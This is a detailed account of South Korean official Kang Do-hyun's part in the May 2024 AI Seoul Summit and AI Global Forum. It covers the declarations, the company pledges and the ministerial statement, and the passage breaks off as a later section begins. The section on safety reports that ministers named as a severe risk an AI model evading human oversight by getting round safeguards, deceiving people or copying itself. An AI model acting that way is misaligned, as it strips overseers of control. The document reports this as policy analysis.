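# Kang Do-hyun and the AI Seoul Summit and AI Global Forum of May 2024

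## Preparing the summit, November 2023 to May 2024

Kang Do-hyun is a South Korean civil servant who was Second Vice Minister at the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology), or MSIT, from February 2024 to 2025. Kang held the post when South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series of international summits on artificial intelligence, after one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Heads of government met by video link on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. South Korea also ran a one-day conference, the AI Global Forum, alongside the ministers' session, and Kang gave a keynote there.

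Three officials rank directly below MSIT's minister. The first vice minister runs science and technology policy, the second vice minister runs ICT policy, including AI, and a third official of equal rank coordinates research programmes and their budgets. President Yoon Suk Yeol replaced all three on 23 February 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon appoints new vice science ministers* (2024), and Kang took over from Park Yun-kyu as second vice minister on 26 February. The second vice minister has traditionally come from inside the ministry. When the post was vacant in May 2022, Lim reported in *ICT Management to be Handled by 2nd Vice Minister* that there was a further argument for an insider because the minister, Lee Jong-ho, was a semiconductor expert with little experience of ICT policy.

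Kang studied diplomacy at Seoul National University and passed the civil service examination in 1994. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, which he joined as an adviser in 2025, he entered government with the first intake of the old Ministry of Information and Communication. From 2018 he held posts in software, AI and ICT policy, and for a time ran the postal service in South Jeolla province. From August 2022 he headed MSIT's Office of ICT Policy, where his duties included AI, software, data and AI semiconductors, according to an OECD speaker's biography. The two biographies differ on his degrees. The OECD's lists a doctorate and a master's in law, while the law firm's lists completed doctoral coursework and a master's in telecommunications engineering.

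### Bletchley Park and the "mini virtual summit"

The UK government called the first summit to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On its opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models through deliberate misuse or loss of human control, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies to address them, which could differ by country. They also said that the companies developing the models had a special duty to test them.

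None of this was binding, and much of it was vague, which left work for a follow-up. On the eve of the Seoul meeting, Nam (2024) pointed out in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that the signatories had promised to identify risks of shared concern but had not got far in naming them.

The follow-up summit was originally planned as a small online meeting. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year later. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), a release on the website of South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described the Korean event as a teleconference to review progress since Bletchley and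 discuss the agenda for the next full summit. Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, repeated the commitment later in November in *The Downing Street Accord* (2023), a broad partnership agreement that mentions the "mini, virtual" summit in part of one bullet point.

South Korea's ministers wanted the Seoul summit to be more than an interim review. Lee, who led the Korean delegation, spoke of "heavy responsibility" and said MSIT would make every effort to let the country lead the international discussion of AI norms alongside the UK. He said MSIT would also study subjects raised at Bletchley, including a framework for safety testing and the creation of AI safety research institutes.

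The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), published in April, described a two-day "AI Seoul Summit" with a virtual session for leaders and an in-person one for ministers. It no longer called the event "mini", and the UK government gave no reason for the larger format.

### From Park Yun-kyu to Kang

MSIT was working on the summit well before Kang became vice minister. In December 2023 Hong Jin-bae, head of the ministry's Network Policy Office, said at an awards ceremony that South Korea would hold an AI safety summit the following May, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Hong Jin-bae, Director at Ministry of Science and ICT* (2023). Kang was then running the ministry's ICT policy office. AI was part of his remit, so he may well have helped with the early planning, but no public record links him to it.

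On 16 February 2024, ten days before he handed over to Kang, Park Yun-kyu met more than 20 experts from companies, universities and research institutes for the first session of a new AI Global Norm Advisory Group. MSIT had set up the group so that Korean industry and academia could influence the summit's agenda and possible agreements. The experts reviewed the results of the Bletchley summit, then discussed how to evaluate the safety of AI systems, what measures companies should take, and what social risks high-performance AI poses. They also discussed the huge amount of electricity AI uses and the resulting carbon emissions. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms... Preparing for Safety Summit*, MSIT planned to meet the group regularly and to use the results in its talks with the UK and other participating countries.

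Meanwhile, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was leading a scientific report that the Bletchley participants had commissioned to review research on the safety of advanced AI. Two Korean professors, Lee Kyung-moo of Seoul National University and Oh Hye-yeon of the technical university KAIST, took part. The hosts planned to release the first version alongside the Seoul summit.

Kang inherited a date, a co-host, an advisory group and much of an agenda. In his inaugural speech, on his first day, he said that South Korea would use the May meeting to secure digital leadership and produce a "Seoul Declaration" embodying its policy vision, according to *Lee Chang-yoon 1st Vice Minister, Kang Do-hyun 2nd Vice Minister* in The Asia Business Daily. Leaders adopted a document under that name on 21 May. Kang also said that successful use of generative AI at home could be worth more than 300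 trillion won a year to an economy that needed a breakthrough.

### The briefing of 2 April 2024

Kang met reporters on 2 April at the government complex in Sejong, the administrative city south of Seoul, to mark his first month in the job. The briefing is the main record of what he said about the summit before it took place. The Asia Business Daily's *Kang Dohyun, Vice Minister of Science and ICT* covers the whole briefing, which dealt with several subjects besides the summit.

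He began with industry, recalling that South Korea had started building its high-speed communications network 30 years earlier and that lively new industries had grown on it. He said AI was now the main field of innovation and the ministry would move fast in April and May to create an AI "ecosystem". He said he had spent his first weeks listening to companies describe their difficulties.

Kang said little about the summit itself. "We are consulting with the UK once a week," he said, and he called the meeting "a very important event and an opportunity to raise our status". Governments were already discussing the harmful side effects of AI, and he wanted South Korea to "go beyond participation and take a central role" in those discussions. These remarks were about the country's standing, and in the reported briefing he did not say which risks the summit should take up or what he hoped governments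 would agree to do about them.

On 20 May, The Asia Business Daily predicted in *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* that the summit would be smaller than Bletchley and attract less attention, because the leaders would meet only online and France was to hold a full in-person summit early the next year. Linda Griffin, head of public policy at the software organisation Mozilla, had already said she would skip Seoul to concentrate on the French summit.

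Kang also told the reporters that "the current AI ecosystem is not sustainable" because AI uses too much power every time it runs. He thought this was clear even without a grand appeal to the global environment. He said that demand for new low-power AI chips was growing, that Korean companies could keep up in that field, and that foreign firms were paying attention to Korean chipmakers with strengths in hardware.

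Kang's argument was ministry policy more than a personal theme. Lee had argued for low-power chips at Bletchley five months earlier, and Park's advisory group had discussed energy in February. But Kang stuck to the argument, and repeated it in July in *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex* (Yoo, 2024). It suited the host country, which could raise a real problem with AI and whose large semiconductor industry could sell part of the solution.

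He also wanted parliament to pass three digital bills before the end of the year. One was the AI Basic Act, which would set the general legal framework for the AI industry. Another would repeal the law on mobile handset subsidies, and the third would let large companies back into public software projects. The AI bill did not pass in time for the summit. In *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada called the delay a sobering reminder of how hard it is to turn principles into action.

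Kang also apologised for slow progress on approving the satellite internet service Starlink for the Korean market. He described a new consultative body with the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator. He called the commission a "friend" and planned to set up a hotline with it.

### Who was responsible for what

The president's office was responsible for the leaders' session, which Yoon co-chaired with Sunak, and its officials briefed the press on 20 May. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of the National Security Office, presented the agenda. Park Sang-wook, Yoon's senior secretary for science and technology, said the summit would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, a Korea JoongAng Daily report on the Korean news portal Daum. Wang said the AI Global Forum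 grew out of proposals Yoon had made in 2023 at the UN General Assembly and at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

After the Bletchley summit, MSIT took on the preparations as the ministry responsible for trustworthy and safe AI, and promised to work closely with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Lee co-chaired the ministers' session as MSIT minister, and the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, gave opening remarks at the AI Global Forum.

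The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led the work on the British side. Its secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, chaired the ministers' session with Lee. The UK government named Imran Shafi, the department's director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, as the two people in charge of its preparations.

The same British announcement named no Korean official in an equivalent role. Kang was the vice minister for the policy area, and his remark about weekly consultations suggests that he at least followed the talks closely. But his "we" could mean himself, his staff or the whole ministry, and he chaired neither session of the summit.

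### Safety, innovation and inclusivity

The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit". The Seoul summit dropped "Safety" from its title and added innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety. The UK government set out all three in *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). On safety, countries and companies were to reaffirm their commitment and develop a roadmap. They were also to "emphasise the importance of promoting innovation within AI development" and, for inclusivity, to "champion the equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits".

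Both added goals, innovation and inclusion, had roots in the Bletchley Declaration, which had already endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and spoken of bridging the digital divide. The evidence suggests that South Korea did more than Britain to raise their rank at the Seoul summit. Korean officials repeatedly presented the wider agenda as the purpose of the meeting. In the joint announcement in April, Lee hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion". Song Sang-hoon, who was in charge of ICT policy at MSIT, said on the eve of the summit that South Korea would present the three goals to the international community, "expanding beyond AI safety alone". Wang made the same point for the president's office and traced the emphasis to Yoon's earlier initiatives, including the Digital Bill of Rights, South Korea's 2023 charter of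 principles for a digital society.

The British texts, by contrast, list safety first, as the focus of discussions, and the other two goals after it. But the UK government also had reasons to welcome talk of innovation, which it called a particular focus of its approach to AI, and Sunak endorsed all three goals in a newspaper article he wrote with Yoon. Neither government published an account of who proposed the three-goal formula. Most likely, the Koreans pushed for it and the British had little reason to resist.

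The two governments also meant somewhat different things by these words. In *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (Son, 2024), a senior official in Yoon's office said that inclusivity meant narrowing the gap in AI between rich countries and the Global South. As an example of a safety problem, the official gave fake news made with deepfakes, calling it a threat to freedom and democracy. Participants at Bletchley had also discussed disinformation, but they mainly feared catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

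No statement that Kang made about the three goals before the summit has been found. The accounts of the goals on record come from Lee, Song, Wang and the two leaders. Song, who by then ran the policy office that Kang had headed until February, spoke about them for the ministry the day before the summit opened.

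## The leaders' session and the AI Global Forum, 21–22 May 2024

The summit opened on the evening of 21 May with the leaders' session, a video conference scheduled for 90 minutes that Yoon and Sunak chaired. Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union agreed to two documents. A small group of company representatives joined the call to report what they had done about safety since Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but the hosts invited it only to the ministers' session the next day. There is no record of Kang taking part in the leaders' session.

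In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published that day, the leaders agreed that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "inter-related goals" and that international talks on AI should cover all three. They wanted countries' AI rules to be compatible, and they supported the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The declaration, which sets no deadlines, also covers the digital divide, linguistic and gender diversity, and the environmental impact of AI.

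An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is more specific. In it, the same governments said they might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, and build tests and data sets together. They hoped to develop an international network for this work. The cautious wording ("may include", "where appropriate") committed nobody to any particular step. CSIS still counted the statement among the summit's substantive results, because it turned the safety institute from an idea a few countries were trying into a cooperative effort.

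Sixteen companies made the day's toughest promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the two host governments had negotiated separately from the leaders' documents. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most capable models and when it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds before the French summit in early 2025, with advice from governments and others where appropriate.

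### Who hosted the AI Global Forum

The forum took place the next day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), a state research institute in Seoul. The ministers' session was held there too, and many of the same people attended both, but they were separate events. Britain co-hosted only the summit. The summit's official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers the leaders' and ministers' sessions but not the forum. When Yoon's office announced the dates in April, it said South Korea would hold the forum and invite senior officials, business figures and academics, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month*.

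It is less clear which Korean ministry was in charge. CSIS named the foreign ministry as the organiser, and the foreign minister, Cho (2024), spoke like a host in *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum*. He welcomed the guests and told them, "We have designed the sessions that will follow" to encourage candid discussion. But Lee, the science minister, also took credit. In the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*, he used "we" for the hosts of both events and said that holding them had given South Korea a leading position.

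Either minister could have meant the government as a whole. Most likely the foreign ministry organised the event and MSIT supplied much of the content on industry and digital policy. Lee announced the companies' pledge at the forum, and Kang gave the keynote on a charter that MSIT had written.

### The opening

The forum was due to run from 9 am to 6 pm. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, Cho and Lee appeared at the opening ceremony. Han made a commercial case for safety, calling it "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. He also pointed to South Korea's support for digital projects in Southeast Asia.

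Cho was more worried about the number of international initiatives on AI. Without coordination, he said, companies would face a patchwork of regulations and people would be unsure how the law protected their rights. South Korea was involved in many of these initiatives, and Cho mentioned the Summit for Democracy it had co-hosted in March, a meeting on military AI it would host with the Netherlands in September, and work at the OECD, the G20 and the UN. The forum added to the number, but he argued that it gave governments, companies and others a place to agree on common priorities.

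Two keynotes followed the companies' pledge, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. In one, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, played music he had made with AI and argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He said the same technology can go into a chatbot, a medical device or a political deepfake, so the law should separate good uses from bad ones. His position is in some tension with the previous day's frontier commitments, under which a company might have to stop developing a model before anyone had built an application with it. Ng also wanted companies to train their workers to use AI safely.

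Marc Raibert, the founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics, said that most robots worked in factories, but that in future they would help elderly and disabled people and work in homes.

The timetable also had a high-level roundtable in the morning and, in the afternoon, expert sessions that the public could watch on YouTube. There appears to be no public account of what participants said at the roundtable or whether Kang attended.

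### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Fourteen companies joined the pledge that Lee announced at the opening. Six were Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. The other eight were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The Asia Business Daily gave the total as 14 but named only 13, leaving out Adobe. *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), from the diplomatic documents archive "The World and Japan" Database, reproduces the official list, which includes Adobe and records that Cisco joined on 13 August.

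The pledge has three parts, one for each of the summit's goals. On safety, the companies promised internal procedures for finding risks, using the results of their own tests, and responding to incidents. They would also consider the results of outside tests, such as those by an AI safety institute, "where appropriate", and work on watermarks and other ways for users to recognise AI-generated content. On innovation, they promised to keep investing in advanced models, work with smaller firms and start-ups, and train specialists, giving internships and technical consulting as examples. On inclusivity, they said they would support research labs and universities, help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and launch services for vulnerable groups.

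Eight companies signed both this pledge and the frontier commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. Those that signed only the commitments included Amazon, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Adobe, Salesforce and four of the Korean companies signed only the pledge. The pledge suited firms that mainly sell AI services as well as those building the largest models.

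The pledge covers more subjects than the frontier commitments but is less demanding. The companies acknowledged those commitments in it, but they did not promise to set risk thresholds, publish safety frameworks by a certain date or stop work on a dangerous model. Much of the section on innovation describes things that technology companies would want to do anyway. There was some follow-up, at least in South Korea, where the six Korean signatories later reported on their risk management, research and internal governance at a meeting on AI safety between government and industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"*.

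### Kang's keynote

Kang spoke at the first expert session, on "Guaranteeing Digital Rights for a Digitally Inclusive Society". Lee was due to co-chair the ministers' session from 2:20 to 5:40 that afternoon, which may be why Kang, his vice minister, represented MSIT. Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University, chaired the discussion. He compared the arrival of AI to Gutenberg's printing press and expected it to change education, law and healthcare just as deeply.

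The main account of the keynote is The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite*, an English translation that contains only two sentences from Kang, so his exact words are uncertain. He said that South Korea had announced the Digital Bill of Rights in September 2023 to propose a new digital order for the age of AI, and had followed it on 21 May with 20 specific policy tasks. He added that South Korea was working with the OECD on a digital society initiative and that more international cooperation was needed. The translation is garbled here, but K-ERC's *What's new in Korea?* (2024), a newsletter on Korean science and technology, lists the launch of a joint initiative with the OECD that month.

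Kang was presenting government policy to a foreign audience. Lee had announced the 20 tasks to the Cabinet the day before, and the government said then that it would promote them at a summit session on digital rights, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to establish AI copyright system by year-end*. This was almost certainly Kang's session. In the remarks on record, he did not discuss frontier models, safety testing or the documents leaders had adopted the previous evening.

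Some critics had said in April that adding other subjects would dilute a series of summits distinguished by its focus on AI safety, and CSIS thought the criticism had some merit. A session on digital rights reflected the wider agenda, but it was part of the forum, and the ministers held their own session on AI safety at the same institute that afternoon.

### The charter and the 20 tasks

Kang's predecessor, Park Yun-kyu, had presented the Digital Bill of Rights on 25 September 2023. It has a preamble and 28 articles in six chapters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*. The first chapter sets out five principles:

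- freedom and rights in the digital environment
- fair access to digital resources and equal opportunity
- a safe and trustworthy digital society
- innovation based on autonomy and creativity
- the advancement of human welfare

The remaining chapters apply these principles in turn. Freedom, for example, means that people should be able to use self-service kiosks without discrimination, and to see, correct, delete and transfer their personal data. Fairness includes protecting digital assets and teaching digital skills. The chapter on welfare covers international rules and the digital divide between countries, which may explain why Yoon (2024) called the fifth principle "solidarity" in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*.

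The charter is not binding. An official guide for general readers, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2024), left specific changes in the law to the responsible ministries, after research and public debate. The plan of 21 May was meant to get that work moving. It had 20 tasks to deal with 52 issues, and the government chose eight tasks as priorities, which Digital Watch's *South Korea announces plan for AI copyright and deepfake management* lists in full:

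- the safety, trustworthiness and ethics of AI
- fake news made with deepfakes
- AI and copyright
- digital disasters, cyber threats and cybercrime
- access to digital services, with alternatives for people who need them
- telemedicine
- the right to disconnect from work
- the right to be forgotten, meaning to have personal records removed from the internet

Copyright is an example of how the plan's tasks were supposed to work. In 2023 Park had told reporters that AI-created works were a separate issue from the charter and that the culture ministry was looking into them. By May 2024 they were one of the plan's priorities. The ministry had a working group on how developers could lawfully obtain training material and whether they should have to disclose what they used. The group also discussed whether AI output deserved protection, how to label and register it, and how to decide when it infringed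 someone's copyright. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Establish AI Copyright Norms* reported that the government would use the group's research on compensation for copyright holders to draw up reforms by the end of the year, including changes to the Copyright Act. The hard questions, such as who should pay whom, were still open.

Other tasks had little to do with AI. One concerned remote consultations between doctors and patients, a long-running domestic issue. South Korea had allowed these temporarily during the Covid-19 pandemic, then as a pilot project from June 2023, and the government now wanted to amend the Medical Service Act to make them permanently legal.

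### What the panellists answered

The panellists broadly welcomed the charter. Lee Sung-woong, who led AI policy at the Korean arm of Amazon Web Services, called it a kind of guardrail that could help companies develop AI responsibly. He said that inclusion should be a priority whenever new technology arrives, and that his company was working to protect children from online exploitation. Amazon had signed the frontier commitments the day before but was not part of the Seoul AI Business Pledge.

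Ha Jung-woo, head of the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, said Naver could improve its models with the data it had accumulated from users, but always obtained their consent first. He said it also had a dedicated team for privacy issues. Ha was describing his own company's conduct, and The Asia Business Daily did not report any challenge from the panel.

The most specific request came from a Polish speaker, whom the newspaper named as Pamela Krilipkowska and described as head of Poland's digital sector. She said Polish teenagers spent more than six hours a day on their phones and needed a safe environment there. She also wanted watermarks on AI-generated content. South Korea's plan already included compulsory watermarks, but the companies in that morning's pledge had promised only to work on methods "where appropriate".

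Cho Jun-hee, chairman of the Korea Software Industry Association, praised the charter's concern for fairness and shared prosperity and agreed that technology must not threaten the safety of society. But he asked for flexible laws, and for consultative bodies where different groups could work out how to balance innovation and safety.

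## The ministers' session and the Seoul Ministerial Statement

The ministers met at KIST on the afternoon of 22 May, while the AI Global Forum continued there. Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan co-chaired the session. According to The Asia Business Daily's *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability*, Lee said in his welcoming remarks that generative AI had developed faster than expected in the six months since he met Donelan at Bletchley. He wanted "concrete and practical measures" for safety and for sustainable AI development.

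The session had two parts. Under the UK government's programme, governments would use the first, on action to strengthen AI safety, to present the work of their AI safety institutes and discuss the risks of frontier models. They could draw on the newly published interim version of Bengio's scientific report. The second part, on sustainability and resilience, dealt with harm that AI could do to society, such as heavy energy use, disruption to jobs, mass-produced disinformation and bias. The organisers argued that technical and industrial progress would last only if governments made society more resilient to these effects.

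### Who attended and who adopted the statement

Nineteen countries attended, along with the European Commission and the United Nations, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. About 30 countries had been invited, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UK government's list of participants has 20 countries because it covers both days of the summit and includes Italy, which had joined the leaders' session.

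Twenty-two people from companies, universities and civil society took part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. The firms present included Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and China's Tencent. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Google DeepMind sent a vice president, Tom Lue.

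More countries adopted the ministerial statement than attended the session. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union. Nine of the 27 are missing from the Japanese list of those at the session: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They presumably agreed through diplomatic channels. Some Korean press reports gave the total as 28 countries, probably because they counted the EU as one.

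China, one of the main countries developing frontier AI, attended the ministers' session but did not adopt the statement, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. Before the summit, The Korea Times (2024) reported that Beijing had confirmed it would send a ranking official to the session. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes*, states that China took part in person and engaged in the discussions on safety, but does not explain why it did not join the statement. The ministers' text still had many more supporters than the leaders' documents of the previous day.

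### Kang and the session

Published accounts of the session name Lee as the Korean chair and speaker, and none mentions Kang. Kang's only known appearance on 22 May was his keynote in one of the forum's afternoon expert sessions. The Asia Business Daily did not report what time he spoke, so he could have attended part of the ministers' session before or after the keynote.

Lee also spoke for the ministry at the press briefing that followed, where he announced that South Korea would open an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory based in Daejeon, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Yoon had told the other leaders the evening before that the country planned to set one up.

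There is no known record of Kang holding bilateral meetings during the summit. *AISI 海外出張報告* (2024), a short trip report by Japan's AI safety institute, lists its delegation's separate meetings with the UK, Canada, the United States, Germany, the EU, two companies and a think tank, but none with South Korea.

The hosts also did not publish drafts of the statement or the names of its negotiators. Some of the weekly consultations with the UK that Kang had mentioned in April probably concerned the text. He may have approved Korean proposals or suggested some himself, but no public record shows that he did either.

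### What the ministers agreed on safety

The statement has a preamble, 13 numbered paragraphs on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and a final section on next steps. In the preamble, the ministers wrote that they wanted "actionable items" to carry out the priorities the leaders had discussed.

The ministers recognised that governments had an "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations, in which someone other than the developer tests a model. This role applied to models that could pose severe risks and that companies developed within a government's own jurisdiction. In practice, it mattered most to the few countries with frontier developers, above all the United States.

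The most ambitious idea was to find thresholds, meaning levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone took measures to reduce them. Governments and researchers might first define a dangerous capability, then measure whether a model has it, leaving safeguards out of account. To judge the risk of a particular model, they might also consider:

- its safeguards, and how well these withstand deliberate attacks
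- its foreseeable uses and misuses
- the larger system in which it runs
- how widely people use it

The ministers planned to work on thresholds with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. Donelan said that companies, under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, would set limits "beyond which they won't release their models", while governments would work out where risks become severe. A model could cross a government threshold and still go on the market, provided its developer had adequate safeguards. The term "red lines" in Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* was too strong, because nothing in the ministers' text would stop a company from building or selling a model.

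The ministers named two dangers that could count as severe. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The clause does not cover governments' own weapons programmes, but the ministers affirmed the importance of existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

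The other danger is a model that could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers considered a model's "propensity" to do so as well as its capability. They also asked for more evidence about models with advanced "agentic" capabilities, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Bletchley Declaration had singled out cybersecurity alongside biotechnology, but the ministers in Seoul did not name cyberattacks as a severe risk.

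The ministers planned to work through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" to share good practice and data for testing models and to write testing guidelines together. The second option allowed countries without a safety institute to take part. The ministers also wanted tests to take account of different languages and cultures. In effect, they offered a looser version of the cooperation that ten countries and the EU had agreed to in the Seoul Statement of Intent.

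### Innovation and inclusivity

On innovation, the ministers promised to make "AI-related resources" easier to obtain for small firms, start-ups, universities and individuals. They did not define these resources or say who would pay for them. They expected AI to improve public services in administration, welfare, education and healthcare, and intended to support its use in manufacturing, logistics and finance. They also thought governments should consider rules on personal data and copyright, which South Korea had made one of its priorities the day before.

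The ministers welcomed work on retraining people to use AI and hoped that it would reduce the burden on employees. They did not mention job losses, although AI's effect on the labour market was a topic for the second part of their session. In paragraph 2.4, which ends the innovation section, they encouraged developers to consider how much energy and other resources they consume, and companies to promote efficient models, low-power AI chips and environmentally friendly data centres.

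The statement's commitments on inclusivity cover differences within countries as well as between them. The ministers promised to promote AI education and digital literacy, and recognised a need for joint research and training with developing countries. They wanted AI systems to reflect cultural and linguistic diversity at every stage from design to use. They also wanted to encourage developing countries to join discussions about using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Kenya and Nigeria adopted the text, but Rwanda was the only African country on the Japanese list of attendees in Seoul.

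### How much the statement binds anyone

The statement is a political text with no penalties, no duty to report progress and no body to monitor it. The verbs show how carefully governments avoided firm obligations:

| Wording | What the ministers applied it to |
|---|---|
| "recognize" | their role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models |
| "encourage" | companies' use of low-power chips and cleaner data centres |
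| "plan to" | sharing test data and identifying thresholds for severe risk |
| "are committed to" | access to AI resources, AI education |

When the ministers recognise a role for governments, they do not promise to perform it, and when they encourage companies to act, they leave the decision to the companies. Their plans are firmer, but they qualified the plan to share test data with "as appropriate" and stated only an "ambition" to produce proposals on thresholds. The strongest phrase, "are committed to", appears four times, all in the sections on innovation and inclusivity rather than the one on safety.

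The UK government overstated the outcome in its press release, writing that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards against models that evade oversight. In the statement, the ministers only acknowledged that it was necessary to prevent misuse and misalignment, including by working with developers.

### Where the low-power chips came from

The statement's passage on low-power chips is the detail closest to something Kang had called for in public. He promoted the chips at his April briefing, The Asia Business Daily reported, and seven weeks later 27 countries and the EU encouraged companies to use them.

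But the policy was older than Kang's time as vice minister. In June 2022 Lee announced a plan to support Korean AI chips by creating early demand for them and training more than 7,000 specialists, according to South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT, 2022). Lee made the case for low-power chips at Bletchley in November 2023, and MSIT reported in the release on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs website that many participants had responded with interest and support.

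In February 2024, Park Yun-kyu's advisory group covered energy within a wider discussion of sustainable AI development. The Asia Business Daily's report did not mention chips, but the subject resembled the second part of the ministers' session in May, so the outline of that agenda existed before Kang took over from Park.

On 25 April, several other ministries jointly issued the South Korean government's *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024), a draft plan for AI and semiconductors. Lightweight, low-power AI was one of its nine technology fields, according to a summary from PACST, the presidential advisory council on science and technology. On the eve of the summit, The Asia Business Daily expected South Korea to present its low-power chips to the other ministers.

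South Korea probably contributed the wording in paragraph 2.4. MSIT told reporters that the statement included South Korea's vision for low-power chips, according to the Philippine News Agency. In the British press release, Lee promised to share successful examples of these chips with other countries, while Donelan did not mention the chips.

Little suggests that Kang was personally responsible. Lee had taken the same position abroad nearly four months before Kang became vice minister. The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* describes how the next science minister, Yoo Sang-im, raised it again in Paris in February 2025. But AI semiconductors had been among Kang's duties as head of the ICT policy office since August 2022, so he may have helped to prepare what Lee said at Bletchley, though no record shows that he did. The simplest explanation is that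 paragraph 2.4 reflects a standing ministry position, which Kang shared and repeated.

### The criticism that the agenda was too wide

CSIS saw some merit in the April criticism that extra topics would dilute the summits. It also noted that attendance was down and press coverage a bit lower than at Bletchley, although it thought this was normal for a "mini summit". The programme partly supports the criticism, since one of the two parts of the ministers' session was mostly about subjects other than the safety of frontier models. The broader agenda also looked likely to last, because French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit.

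CSIS replied mainly that governments were gaining the means to test AI themselves. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced safety institutes, following the United States and the UK, and the European Commission's AI Office was to do the same job for the EU. The leaders' Statement of Intent gave these bodies a basis for cooperation. According to Japan AISI, many countries in Seoul wanted a global network of safety organisations and an agreed division of work among them.

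The ministers' text is also some evidence against the critics. Its safety section is longer than the sections on innovation and inclusivity combined, and more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what could make a model dangerous. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) credited the ministers with furthering the leaders' commitments in areas such as chemical weapons. The other topics may even have helped attract countries that have no frontier developers but want education, research partnerships and access to technology.

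The extra subjects took up time in Seoul, but the agreed text still covered safety. A more serious weakness is that the safety clauses, though detailed, let each government decide whether to act on them.

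## What Kang said afterwards and what followed, 2024 to 2026

About eight weeks after the summit, Kang gave his fullest known account of his views on AI policy. Choonsik Yoo of MLex, a news service that covers regulation, interviewed him for almost an hour and published three articles on 16 July 2024.

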